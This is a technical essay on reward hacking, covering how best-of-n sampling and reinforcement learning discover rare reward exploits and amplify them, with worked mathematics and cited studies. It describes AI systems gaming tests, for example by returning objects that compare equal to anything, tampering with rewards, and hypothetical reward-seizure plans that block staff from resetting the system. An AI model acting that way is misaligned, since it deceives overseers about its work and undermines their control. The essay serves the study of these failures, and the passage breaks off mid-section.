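# Search compute and the discovery of rare reward exploits

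## What reward exploits are and what it means to search for them harder

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system that learns from a score earns a high score through behaviour that its designers did not have in mind and would not have wanted. It arises because designers can seldom measure what they want, so they measure something close to it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists some familiar stand-ins: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence at a task, and unit tests (short automatic checks on a program) for working code. The proxy reward is the score on which developers train or select a system, and the true reward is what they wanted that score to measure. An exploit is behaviour that earns high proxy reward without doing what the designers intended. Reward hacking is the use of exploits in training, in evaluation or after release.

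Some reward exploits are easy for any system to find, while others turn up only after a long search. Developers now use far more computing power to search for high scores than they did ten years ago, so it matters which exploits only a heavy search finds.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the textbook case. The company's researchers trained an agent, a program that acts in an environment and receives rewards, to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players understand the goal as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well.

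The agent steered into an isolated lagoon, where it drove in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing its turns to arrive just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way on the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The game score was the proxy reward, finishing the race was the true reward, and circling in the lagoon was the exploit.

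The agent's learning had worked correctly. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for steps on the way to a goal, and explains that this reward made going in circles the optimal behaviour. Better optimisation would therefore still have led the agent to the lagoon. The layout of the game mattered as much as the scoring rule. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, doubt that the agent would have learned to circle on a track without a lagoon. They loosely divide exploits into those where the scoring rule itself is flawed, as in the boat race, and those where the rule is reasonable but a bug or omission in the environment lets the agent skip the challenge.

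Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the conflict between the two rewards a mathematical form. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which a system chooses its actions. Write J for the total reward that a policy earns on average. The proxy and true rewards are "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

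Both inequalities hold if π finishes the race and π′ circles in the lagoon. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the system may adopt any policy, including those that choose partly at random, every pair of rewards meets this definition unless one of the two is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. The definition is strict, since a trivial disagreement between the two rewards counts as much as a disastrous one. The proof establishes only that a bad pair of policies exists. The paper uses "optimising" to mean running a search that tends towards policies with higher proxy reward, and it assumes nothing about the path the search takes. Skalse and colleagues left to later work the question of whether a search with a limited budget ever reaches the harmful policy.

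Other definitions add a threshold. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a system as reward hacking only when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below that of some base policy, because the designer would then have done better to keep the base policy. The circling boat qualifies if the base policy is ordinary human play, but arguably not if it is an untrained policy that also never reached the finish line. The looser definition doesn't depend on the choice of base policy, because it covers any behaviour that earns reward without doing the intended job.

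### Three ways to search harder

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The policy takes in the current situation, such as a game screen or the text so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next action. It makes many complete attempts at a task, called rollouts. A scorer gives each rollout a proxy reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actions in high-scoring rollouts slightly more probable. The cycle then repeats. The true reward affects training only if the proxy tracks it.

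Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) state in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy samples it and the scorer rewards it. Once an exploit meets both conditions, ordinary learning can strengthen it. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call this optimisation amplification, in which search pressure pushes a powerful policy towards the regions where the proxy is least reliable.

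Developers can put more computing power into the search in three ways. One is to build a larger network or train it for longer, which makes a lasting change to the policy itself. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that weight updates can make behaviour that was once extremely unlikely reachable in practice and repeatable on other inputs.

They can also leave the policy unchanged and have it make more attempts at the same task. Keeping the attempt with the highest proxy reward out of n is called best-of-n. This procedure can only return outputs that the policy already produces some of the time, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on n and on how often the policy produces that exploit.

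A system can also search harder by working longer within a single attempt. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering. A tree search tries several continuations from the current position, estimates where each one leads, and focuses its remaining effort on the branches that look best. In both cases, the result of one step can guide the next, unlike when a system starts the task afresh a hundred times.

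A system's search budget is the number of attempts, search steps or reasoning tokens it may use on a task. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. The budget excludes network size and training length, because developers set those before the system receives the task.

More computing power does not guarantee more exploits. Wahi distinguishes what a method can represent from what a particular search finds. A large network may be capable of an elaborate exploit that its training never comes close to finding, while a much simpler search over prompts finds it early.

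### What makes an exploit rare

Wahi gives a worked example with five possible outputs, which is small enough to compute exactly. The system produces them with probabilities of 50, 30, 16, 3.5 and 0.5 percent, and their average true reward is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose that the scorer badly overrates the most common output, which is actually worthless. Even a restricted method of optimisation, a stand-in for small changes to a prompt, then lowers the true reward to about 0.04. If the scorer instead overrates the two rarest outputs, the same method raises the true reward to 0.60. Best-of-n does better at first, reaching 0.68, but the true reward falls towards 0.10 as n grows towards 4,096, because the selected output is by then almost always the one that the system produces once in 200 draws. These numbers are invented and are not evidence about real models, but they show why rarity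 and computing power should be considered together. A common exploit does damage even under weak optimisation, whereas a rare one can stay harmless until the search is strong.

An exploit can be rare because the system in its current state is unlikely to produce it. Language models assign some probability to almost every string of text, but that probability may be far too small to matter. Lyu and colleagues measured it for a small model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They looked for 14 families of junk answers, such as a lone opening brace or the bare words "Thought process:", that are known to fool language models judging mathematics. Of the model's 174,760 answers, 19 belonged to any of these families. At 256 answers per training step, that is about one junk answer every 36 steps, and the judge would not necessarily accept it. In control runs of 300 steps, the model never took up an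 exploit. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the junk answers in the model's earlier training to study what happened next, so their results show more about what happens to an exploit that a policy already produces than about how a policy finds one on its own.

A low initial rate of hacking does not guarantee safety either. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and found that hacking could become dominant sooner in policies that rarely hacked at first than in policies that started out hacking more.

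An exploit can also be rare because it takes many steps. If it takes ten, and each succeeds half the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole sequence succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Intended goals can be hard to reach for the same reason, and NetHack, a dungeon game that researchers use to test learning agents, is a severe case. To win, the player must reach the bottom of the dungeon, take an amulet and carry it back to the surface. According to Dharna and colleagues, agents do this so seldom that a reward for winning alone gives them nothing to learn from. A long exploit is hard to learn for the same reason, unless the proxy happens to reward some of its steps.

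The system may also lack knowledge that the exploit requires. For example, if a test compares a program's answer with the correct one, the program can pass by returning an object defined to compare as equal to anything. To write that program, the system needs to know how the programming language compares objects and to suspect that the test relies on this. More attempts do little to supply missing knowledge. A larger or better-trained network may already have it, and a system that can explore its environment may find it there. The agents in Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) can read files and run commands, and they come across weak points in the scoring set-up, such as a parser or a metadata file, during ordinary exploration.

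### Finding an exploit and using it

The circling boat found the exploit by performing it, without a separate decision to use it, and the score reinforced the behavior. A language model that reasons in text can find an exploit without using it, as when it describes a flaw in a test and then solves the problem honestly.

The discovery rate is the probability that a system finds a given exploit within a given search budget. The use rate is the probability that it acts on an exploit it has found. What most studies report is neither of these but the share of attempts in which the system hacked, which is roughly the product of the two:

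hacking rate = discovery rate × use rate.

Two systems that hack equally often can differ in how much more they would hack with more search. A system that finds an exploit in 80 percent of tasks and uses it in 10 percent of those cases hacks 8 percent of the time. So does a system that finds an exploit in 10 percent of tasks and uses it in 80 percent of those cases. With unlimited search and unchanged use rates, the first system's hack rate could rise to at most 10 percent, and the second's to at most 80 percent.

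An experiment by Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, suggests that a model can learn to identify exploits well before it uses them consistently. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests that left three known ways to cheat. To track what the model had learned about these, they showed it programs that passed the tests without solving the problem, and asked whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it and why. The model's answers began to identify the cheating mechanisms at around training step 103, but sustained cheating started only at about step 164.

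At about step 180, when the model was cheating in 40 percent of rollouts, they switched a copy of it to the true reward. Cheating fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and then to 3 percent, but the score for exploit knowledge hardly moved from about 0.73. When they brought back the faulty tests after 80 steps, cheating rose to a quarter of rollouts in 22 steps. The original training had taken 164 steps to reach that rate.

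That is one coding set-up, and its questions show the model a finished exploit. Recognising an exploit is easier than inventing one, so the probe score probably overstates how often the model would discover exploits itself. Even so, it seems sound to conclude that a fall in published hacking rates need not mean that a system has lost the ability to hack.

A bare hacking rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, recommends reporting any such rate with the system's opportunity to inspect the tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and a check on whether the behaviour persists after someone closes the loophole. It also cites a benchmark that recorded exploit rates of 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, a related model with further reinforcement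 learning. R1-Zero could be better at finding loopholes, more likely to use the ones it finds, or both. Comparisons across models of different strength are ambiguous in the same way, and Rogero finds their results mixed, with stronger models sometimes exploiting less.

### Tampering with the reward, and seizing it

The boat agent gamed a fixed scoring rule without touching the counter that kept the score. If it had written a larger number into the game's memory, that would have been reward tampering, which means changing the process that computes or delivers the reward. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They consider the line between tampering and gaming somewhat blurred, because a reward function could in principle penalise any tampering whose effects it registers.

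A reward-seizure plan is a more ambitious plan, with several steps, to gain control of the process that delivers the reward and then keep it. Keeping control makes the plan much harder, because people who notice a corrupted score normally repair it. For the boat agent, such a plan would have meant taking over the computer that ran the game and preventing OpenAI's staff from resetting it. A network trained on CoastRunners could not have come close to representing that plan, let alone finding it.

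Seizure plans are thus rare for all the reasons other exploits are. They are improbable as ordinary behaviour, they fail if any of many steps fails, and they require knowledge of the machinery and people behind the score. Their reward also arrives late, which affects whether a system that found such a plan would choose it. The first question is whether more computing power finds more exploits and, if so, how suddenly. The second is whether reward-seizure plans appear along the same curve as ordinary exploits, or whether a search that readily finds ordinary exploits still fails to find seizure plans.

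## How repeated sampling finds rare exploits and selection puts them to use

The simplest way to look for a rare exploit is to have an unchanged policy attempt the same task repeatedly. The policy doesn't learn between attempts, so the chance of finding the exploit can be calculated as it would be for repeated dice rolls. That calculation gives a baseline for judging cleverer kinds of search.

### The chance of at least one hit

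Let p be the probability that a single attempt contains the exploit. One attempt misses with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt independently finds the exploit with probability p, then N attempts find it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is small, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−pN), so the chance of finding the exploit depends almost entirely on pN, the average number of hits. While pN is well below 1, that chance is roughly pN, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles it. At pN = 3, the chance of missing every time is e^(−3), or about 5 percent. A search therefore needs about 3/p attempts for a 95 percent chance of finding the exploit.

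For an exploit that turns up once in 100,000 attempts (p = 0.00001), the numbers are:

| Attempts | Average number of hits | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |

If each attempt has a probability p of 1 in 100,000 of finding an exploit, a developer who tests 1,000 attempts will see nothing 99 times out of 100, while a run of 300,000 attempts has about a 95 percent chance of finding it. When p is unknown and N attempts produce no hit, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that p is below about 3/N. A clean test of 1,000 attempts is therefore compatible with p = 0.003, which would produce about 300 hits in a run of 100,000.

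Lyu and colleagues counted junk answers in a small model's output at a rate that corresponds to a p of about 1 in 9,200. At that rate, it takes about 27,600 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A training run can generate that many attempts much more easily than people can check them by hand.

Repeated sampling is much less effective at finding exploits with many steps. If each step succeeds half the time, a ten-step exploit needs about 3,000 attempts, a twenty-step exploit about 3 million, and a forty-step exploit about 3 trillion. But a policy that gets each step right 90 percent of the time needs only about 200 attempts for the same forty steps. For long exploits, improving the reliability of each step therefore helps far more than any practical number of repetitions.

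### Many tasks at once

Developers usually sample on thousands of tasks, and p differs from one to the next. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics, programming and formal proof, and recorded coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. For Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, coverage on a set of competitive programming problems rose from 0.02 percent with one attempt per problem to 7.1 percent with 10,000. For Pythia-160M, a much smaller research model, coverage on a set of mathematics problems rose from 0.27 to 57 percent.

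If c is coverage after k attempts, then −log c often fell roughly as a power law, a·k^(−b), with constants a and b that depended on the model and the problem set. Under a power law, multiplying the attempts by ten always divides −log c by the same factor. When Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of k for models of one family, the curves had similar slopes and differed mainly by a sideways shift. A sideways shift on that axis corresponds to multiplying the number of attempts by a constant, so within a family a better-trained model acts much like a weaker one with a larger sampling budget.

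The power law is puzzling because the formula above implies that the failure rate on any single task falls exponentially, which is much faster. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed the exponential fall on individual problems and traced the power law to the spread of p across problems.

Suppose that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks. The average failure rate after k attempts is then the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(k + 1). It is about 1 percent after 100 attempts and still about 0.1 percent after 1,000. By contrast, a single task with p = 0.01 has a failure rate of 37 percent after 100 attempts and 0.004 percent after 1,000. In the mixture, the tasks that remain unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k. Further sampling solves the easier of these tasks, but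 others with even lower p remain unsolved.

How fast the average improves depends on how many very hard tasks there are. Schaeffer and colleagues proved, under mild conditions, that −log c falls as k^(−b) exactly when the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). They checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests used in jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safety training, against several well-known models. On one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, attack success rose faster than any power law. The attackers had succeeded on every request within their budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average's improvement.

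Both papers count correct answers or successful jailbreaks, not reward exploits. The formula for a single task still applies, since it does not depend on what counts as a hit, but the spread of p across tasks may differ for exploits. If exploits depend on quirks of individual tasks, the share of tasks with a hit should rise slowly over many orders of magnitude in attempts. If all the tasks share one flawed scoring script, p could be nearly the same everywhere. The share would then rise from 1 percent to 95 percent within a 300-fold increase in attempts, which would look like a jump on a graph covering six orders of magnitude.

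### Forecasting from a small test

A developer who cannot run 300,000 test attempts might still estimate what they would produce. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried this with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. They estimated each prompt's probability of producing a bad output, which they call its elicitation probability, instead of recording whether it produced one. A prompt that produces no bad output in one trial may still have an elicitation probability of 0.001, and such probabilities provide information about rarer, more dangerous prompts.

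The method converts each elicitation probability q into a score, ψ = −log(−log q), which stretches out differences among small probabilities. For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ becomes linear in ψ at high scores. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it. To forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 prompts, they used the line to find the score that 1 in 90,000 prompts should exceed, then converted that score back into a probability.

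Their main experiment tested requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the score of the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), although 72 percent fell within a factor of ten. A simpler method of fitting a bell curve to all the scores missed by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 250). For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten.

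The direction of the error also matters for safety, and the simpler method underestimated the risk in 72 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method. The difference was larger when estimating the share of prompts that would routinely produce the behaviour, with average errors of about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the extreme-value method and 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler one. Extrapolating from typical behaviour therefore appears to be a poor way to estimate the tail.

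In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues varied the standing instructions given to a model and asked it synthetic two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Answering such questions is quite different from acting as an agent in a real environment.

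The same method could in principle forecast reward exploits, but it needs a way to recognise one. It also assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the later ones, and Jones and colleagues checked it only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test. The fitted line can't be used to predict an exploit that first becomes possible in a new kind of task. A small test will also miss a second, steeper part of the tail if none of its ten highest scores falls there.

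### How best-of-n uses an exploit

Under best-of-n, whether a system uses an exploit it has found depends only on the scores. If the exploit outscores every other output, best-of-n returns it whenever it appears among the n samples. The use rate is then 1, and the final answer is the exploit with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability that a single attempt produces it. An exploit that the policy produces once in 1,000 attempts becomes the final answer 63 percent of the time when n is 1,000, without any change to the network.

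But many tests only pass or fail a program, so exploits and honest solutions get the same top score. Suppose an attempt is honest and correct with probability h and passes by an exploit with probability p, and the selector picks at random among the attempts that pass. The chance that a passing answer is an exploit is p/(p + h), regardless of n. With p = 0.00001 and h = 0.1, about one selected answer in 10,000 is an exploit. If the policy cannot solve the task honestly, h is zero and every selected answer is an exploit. Under pass/fail scoring, a larger n therefore causes harm mainly on tasks that the system cannot solve honestly, because it turns failures that people would have noticed into false successes.

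Researchers usually measure how far selection has moved a system from its original policy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is the average, over the new outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. For best-of-n it has a short derivation. Rank all possible outputs by proxy reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single random attempt is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of n attempts ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so its density at u is n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this density over the selected outputs gives

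KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where the logarithm is the natural one and the unit is called a nat. The formula assumes that no two outputs tie. For n = 1,000 it gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, and for n = 60,000 it gives 10.0 nats.

The density n·u^(n−1) never exceeds n, so best-of-n can make any given output at most n times more probable. This increase is less visible in the KL divergence, which grows roughly as log n. Going from 1,000 to 60,000 attempts adds only about 4 nats, but it gives the search about the same chance of finding an exploit that is 60 times rarer.

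### Over-optimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard measurement of how the true reward changes under this pressure. It studied reward models, which are networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers train chatbots against such models because they cannot ask a person about every answer. Testing the result properly would need a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's score from the gold model, which served as the true reward.

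The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of KL, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

In both curves, α is the early gain per unit of d, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 and found that it still fit. This is stronger evidence for the curve than a good fit to the data they used to choose it.

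Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original policy for the same gain, so KL distance is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. They looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. Penalizing KL during training made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve it at a given KL distance, so the effect was much like stopping training sooner.

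Larger proxy models were harder to exploit. As proxy size increased, both coefficients for best-of-n changed smoothly and the peak gold score rose. More preference data also helped above about 2,000 comparisons; below that, the proxies were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that this work did not give an explicit law for the amount of data.

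Gao and colleagues optimised policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy and found that the larger policy did not over-optimise more. It began with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same as the smaller policy's. This is evidence against the view that a larger network always finds more flaws in its reward. However, the comparison covers only two sizes from one family of models, now several years old, and Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

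The curves also average over many prompts. As with coverage, a smooth average can hide abrupt changes on individual prompts, where a bad answer with a high score is selected as soon as it is sampled. These smooth curves are therefore weak evidence that rare exploits emerge gradually.

The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on human preferences, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true reward. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape.

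### When the score's errors take over

Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked how large the proxy's errors must be for selection to stop helping altogether. They wrote the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The answer depended on the tail of X, meaning how often extremely large errors occur.

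An error is light-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially, as in a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly. When the error X is light-tailed and independent of the true reward V, a very high score is probably due partly to real quality. If V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected outputs keeps rising as the score threshold rises. When X is heavy-tailed and V is not, an extreme score almost always comes from one enormous error, such as a rare exploit worth a vast number of points. As the threshold rises, the average V of the selected outputs then falls back to what it was without selection.

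A KL penalty does not prevent a policy from exploiting rare reward errors. Suppose an output occurs once in a million attempts and mistakenly scores a million points. Raising its frequency to one in 10,000 increases the KL divergence by less than 0.0005 nats but adds about 100 points to the average proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the reward is heavy-tailed, for any target average proxy reward, there are policies that reach it with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original policy. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy.

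They also checked two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On text written by a language model, the larger one's scores looked roughly bell-shaped. A deliberate search found some high-scoring strings, but they were so improbable, and their scores so modest, that using one of them 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of over 13 nats for a gain of about 0.02. These reward models therefore seem to be light-tailed. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality, as the reassuring theorems require, and they expect that future rewards could have heavier tails. A bounded reward, such as a pass/fail test, rules out the heavy tail, but exploits and honest answers can still receive the same score, as described above.

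### How large n should be

If more sampling first helps and then harms, a developer can try to stop at the peak. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that under best-of-n the average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, so there is at most one peak to find. The average may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The proof assumes that the true reward is bounded but assumes nothing about how good the proxy is.

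A rare exploit puts that peak surprisingly early. Suppose that the true reward of an output equals its rank u on the scale from 0 to 1, except that the top-ranked share p consists of exploits worth nothing. Integrating over the density n·u^(n−1) gives an average true reward of

n/(n + 1) × (1 − p)^(n+1).

With p = 0.001, this value rises from 0.50 for a single attempt to a peak of 0.94 at n = 31, then falls to 0.37 by n = 1,000. The peak lies near the square root of 1/p, where the chance of sampling the exploit is still only about 3 percent. Past the peak, more samples improve the best honest answer only slightly, while the risk of the exploit keeps growing in proportion to n.

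HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, computes the best n from a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. They tested it on 60,000 answers to one prompt, after altering the scores so that the proxy was wrong only at the top. When the two rewards disagreed on the top 5 percent, a tuned form of selection that sometimes passes over the highest score gained about 10 percent in true reward over ordinary best-of-n, starting at an n of about 50. In a more realistic test with trained reward models, tuning again found the peak in true reward wherever hacking appeared. The procedure's weakness is that it can't detect an exploit missing from its calibration sample. By the 3/p rule, capturing an exploit with p = 0.001 takes about 3,000 attempts with true scores. With a smaller sample, true reward may appear only to improve as n grows, and the procedure may recommend sampling without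 limit.

Two tests from 2026 show that the fall in true reward also occurs without synthetic gold models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, used a reward model to select one, and checked it against the known correct answer. They also tried a correction in which a second network learns to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers, and its prediction error is used to penalize unusual ones. They trained this network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two other problem sets.

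| Percent correct: best n → n = 512 | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On BigBench-Hard, heavy selection by the reward model alone reduced accuracy to a tenth of its peak. The most accurate rule was to choose the most typical answer without using the reward model's score. This is good evidence that the drop comes from unusual answers that the reward model overrates, but the penalty on unusual answers would hurt performance on tasks where the best honest answer is also unusual.

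Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If both kinds of score follow bell curves, the averages decide the contest at small n and the spreads decide it at large n. Best-of-n improves at first and later fails when correct answers have the higher average, μ_c > μ_w, but incorrect answers vary more, σ_w > σ_c. The incorrect answers catch up at roughly

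n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

This threshold is very sensitive to the spreads. With averages one unit apart, n* is about 260 if the spreads differ by 0.3 and about 270,000 if they differ by 0.2. A developer would have to measure the spreads precisely to know which case applies.

Yano and colleagues applied six reward models to the data of Brown and colleagues, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers scored higher on average across the settings, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, so the conditions for a late decline seem to be common. They built a stopping rule that estimates the two curves from the scores, without knowing which answers are correct. With a reward model that was especially prone to the decline, the rule improved accuracy on the affected problems and saved computation. It did not raise accuracy where best-of-n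 was still improving. The rule treats the higher-scoring group of answers as correct, so it could go wrong if a common exploit formed that group.

### Where the arithmetic fails

If p varies between contexts, attempts that all share one context are less likely to find an exploit than the formula predicts from the average p. Samples from one policy on one prompt are independent given that prompt, but p may depend heavily on the prompt's wording or on the files an agent happens to see. Suppose an exploit appears in 10 percent of attempts under one version of a task in a hundred, and never under the others. The average p is then 0.001. If each of 3,000 attempts uses a randomly chosen version, the chance of at least one hit is about 95 percent, but if all 3,000 use the same randomly chosen version, it is 1 percent. A test on a single prompt can therefore miss exploits that ordinary users soon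 run into because their requests vary.

Some exploits have zero probability p of appearing in any attempt, so repeated sampling will never find them. None of the eight Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tried on competitive programming solved any problem, even with 10,000 attempts per problem, probably because they had seen too little code in training. We cannot tell from such failures whether p is zero or just far below 1 in 10,000. Many language-model systems discard the least likely tokens at each step, which makes some strings impossible to generate. Removing an agent's permission to edit a test file likewise prevents it from editing the file on any attempt, whereas an exploit that is only made less likely can still appear given enough attempts.

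Sampling can also produce an exploit that goes unused because the scorer ranks another output higher. Brown and colleagues saw this happen to correct answers on mathematics problems. As the number of samples rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had produced a correct answer rose from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. When majority vote or a reward model chose the final answer, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent, so nearly all the newly found correct answers went unselected. A rare exploit with a middling score goes unselected in the same way, and one with a high score may still rank below a different exploit. If developers close the loophole behind the top-ranked exploit, the next-ranked one is selected instead.

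The formula also assumes that p stays fixed throughout the search. But p changes once later attempts build on earlier ones, or once a developer trains the policy on the hits. Such training can make a one-in-100,000 behaviour common within a single run.

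## How reinforcement learning turns a rare exploit into usual behaviour

In reinforcement learning, unlike repeated sampling, each hit changes the policy that makes the next attempts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version for language models, scores a group of G attempts at the same task at each step. It then makes the text of above-average attempts more probable and the text of below-average attempts less probable. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of coding agents, points out that this reinforces a high-scoring exploit just as it would reinforce a real solution.

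### What one hit does

*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) notes that if every attempt in a group earns the same reward, none is above average and the policy learns nothing from that group. Suppose a policy never solves a task honestly but finds an exploit once in 1,000 attempts (p = 0.001). Then 1.6 percent of groups of 16 attempts include the exploit, as do 6.2 percent of groups of 64, and the policy learns only from those groups.

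GRPO gives a rare success a large weight. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly the update reinforces or discourages that attempt. For pass/fail rewards, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) for each success, where p is the share of attempts in the group that succeed. For a lone success in a group of G, p is 1/G, so the advantage is √(G − 1), which is 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. When half the attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.

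### How fast an exploit grows

A policy with only two behaviours is simple enough to work through by hand. With probability p, it produces the exploit and receives reward 1; otherwise, it fails honestly and receives reward 0. A single parameter, the logit θ = log(p/(1 − p)), controls the policy. A small change in θ changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much.

The average reward is simply p. A plain policy gradient, which follows the slope of the average reward, therefore raises θ at a rate ηp(1 − p), where η is the learning rate. Multiplying by p(1 − p) again gives the growth of p itself:

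dp/dt = η p²(1 − p)².

One factor of p appears because hits are rare, and another because a given change in the logit barely moves a small probability. This equation implies that 1/p falls at the steady rate η while p is small. An exploit that starts at p₀ therefore needs about 1/(ηp₀) steps to become common, so halving its starting frequency doubles the number of steps.

Dividing by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), weakens that dependence. Growth becomes

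dp/dt = η [p(1 − p)]^(3/2),

and 1/√p now falls at the steady rate η/2. The wait is about 2/(η√p₀), so halving the starting frequency lengthens it by only 41 percent.

The square-root rule assumes that each group is large enough to give a good estimate of p, so it fails when hits are rarer than one per group. A group with k hits moves θ by η√(k(G − k))/G. When p is far below 1/G, nearly every group with any hits has exactly one, and the average change in θ is about η√(G − 1)·p. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same factor of √(G − 1). The wait is then about 1/(η√(G − 1)·p₀), which is still proportional to 1/p₀. Normalization therefore shortens the wait for a very rare exploit by a constant factor, and the square-root rule applies only once p is above about 1/G.

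For a policy that starts at p = 0.001, with η set to 1, the equations give these average numbers of steps:

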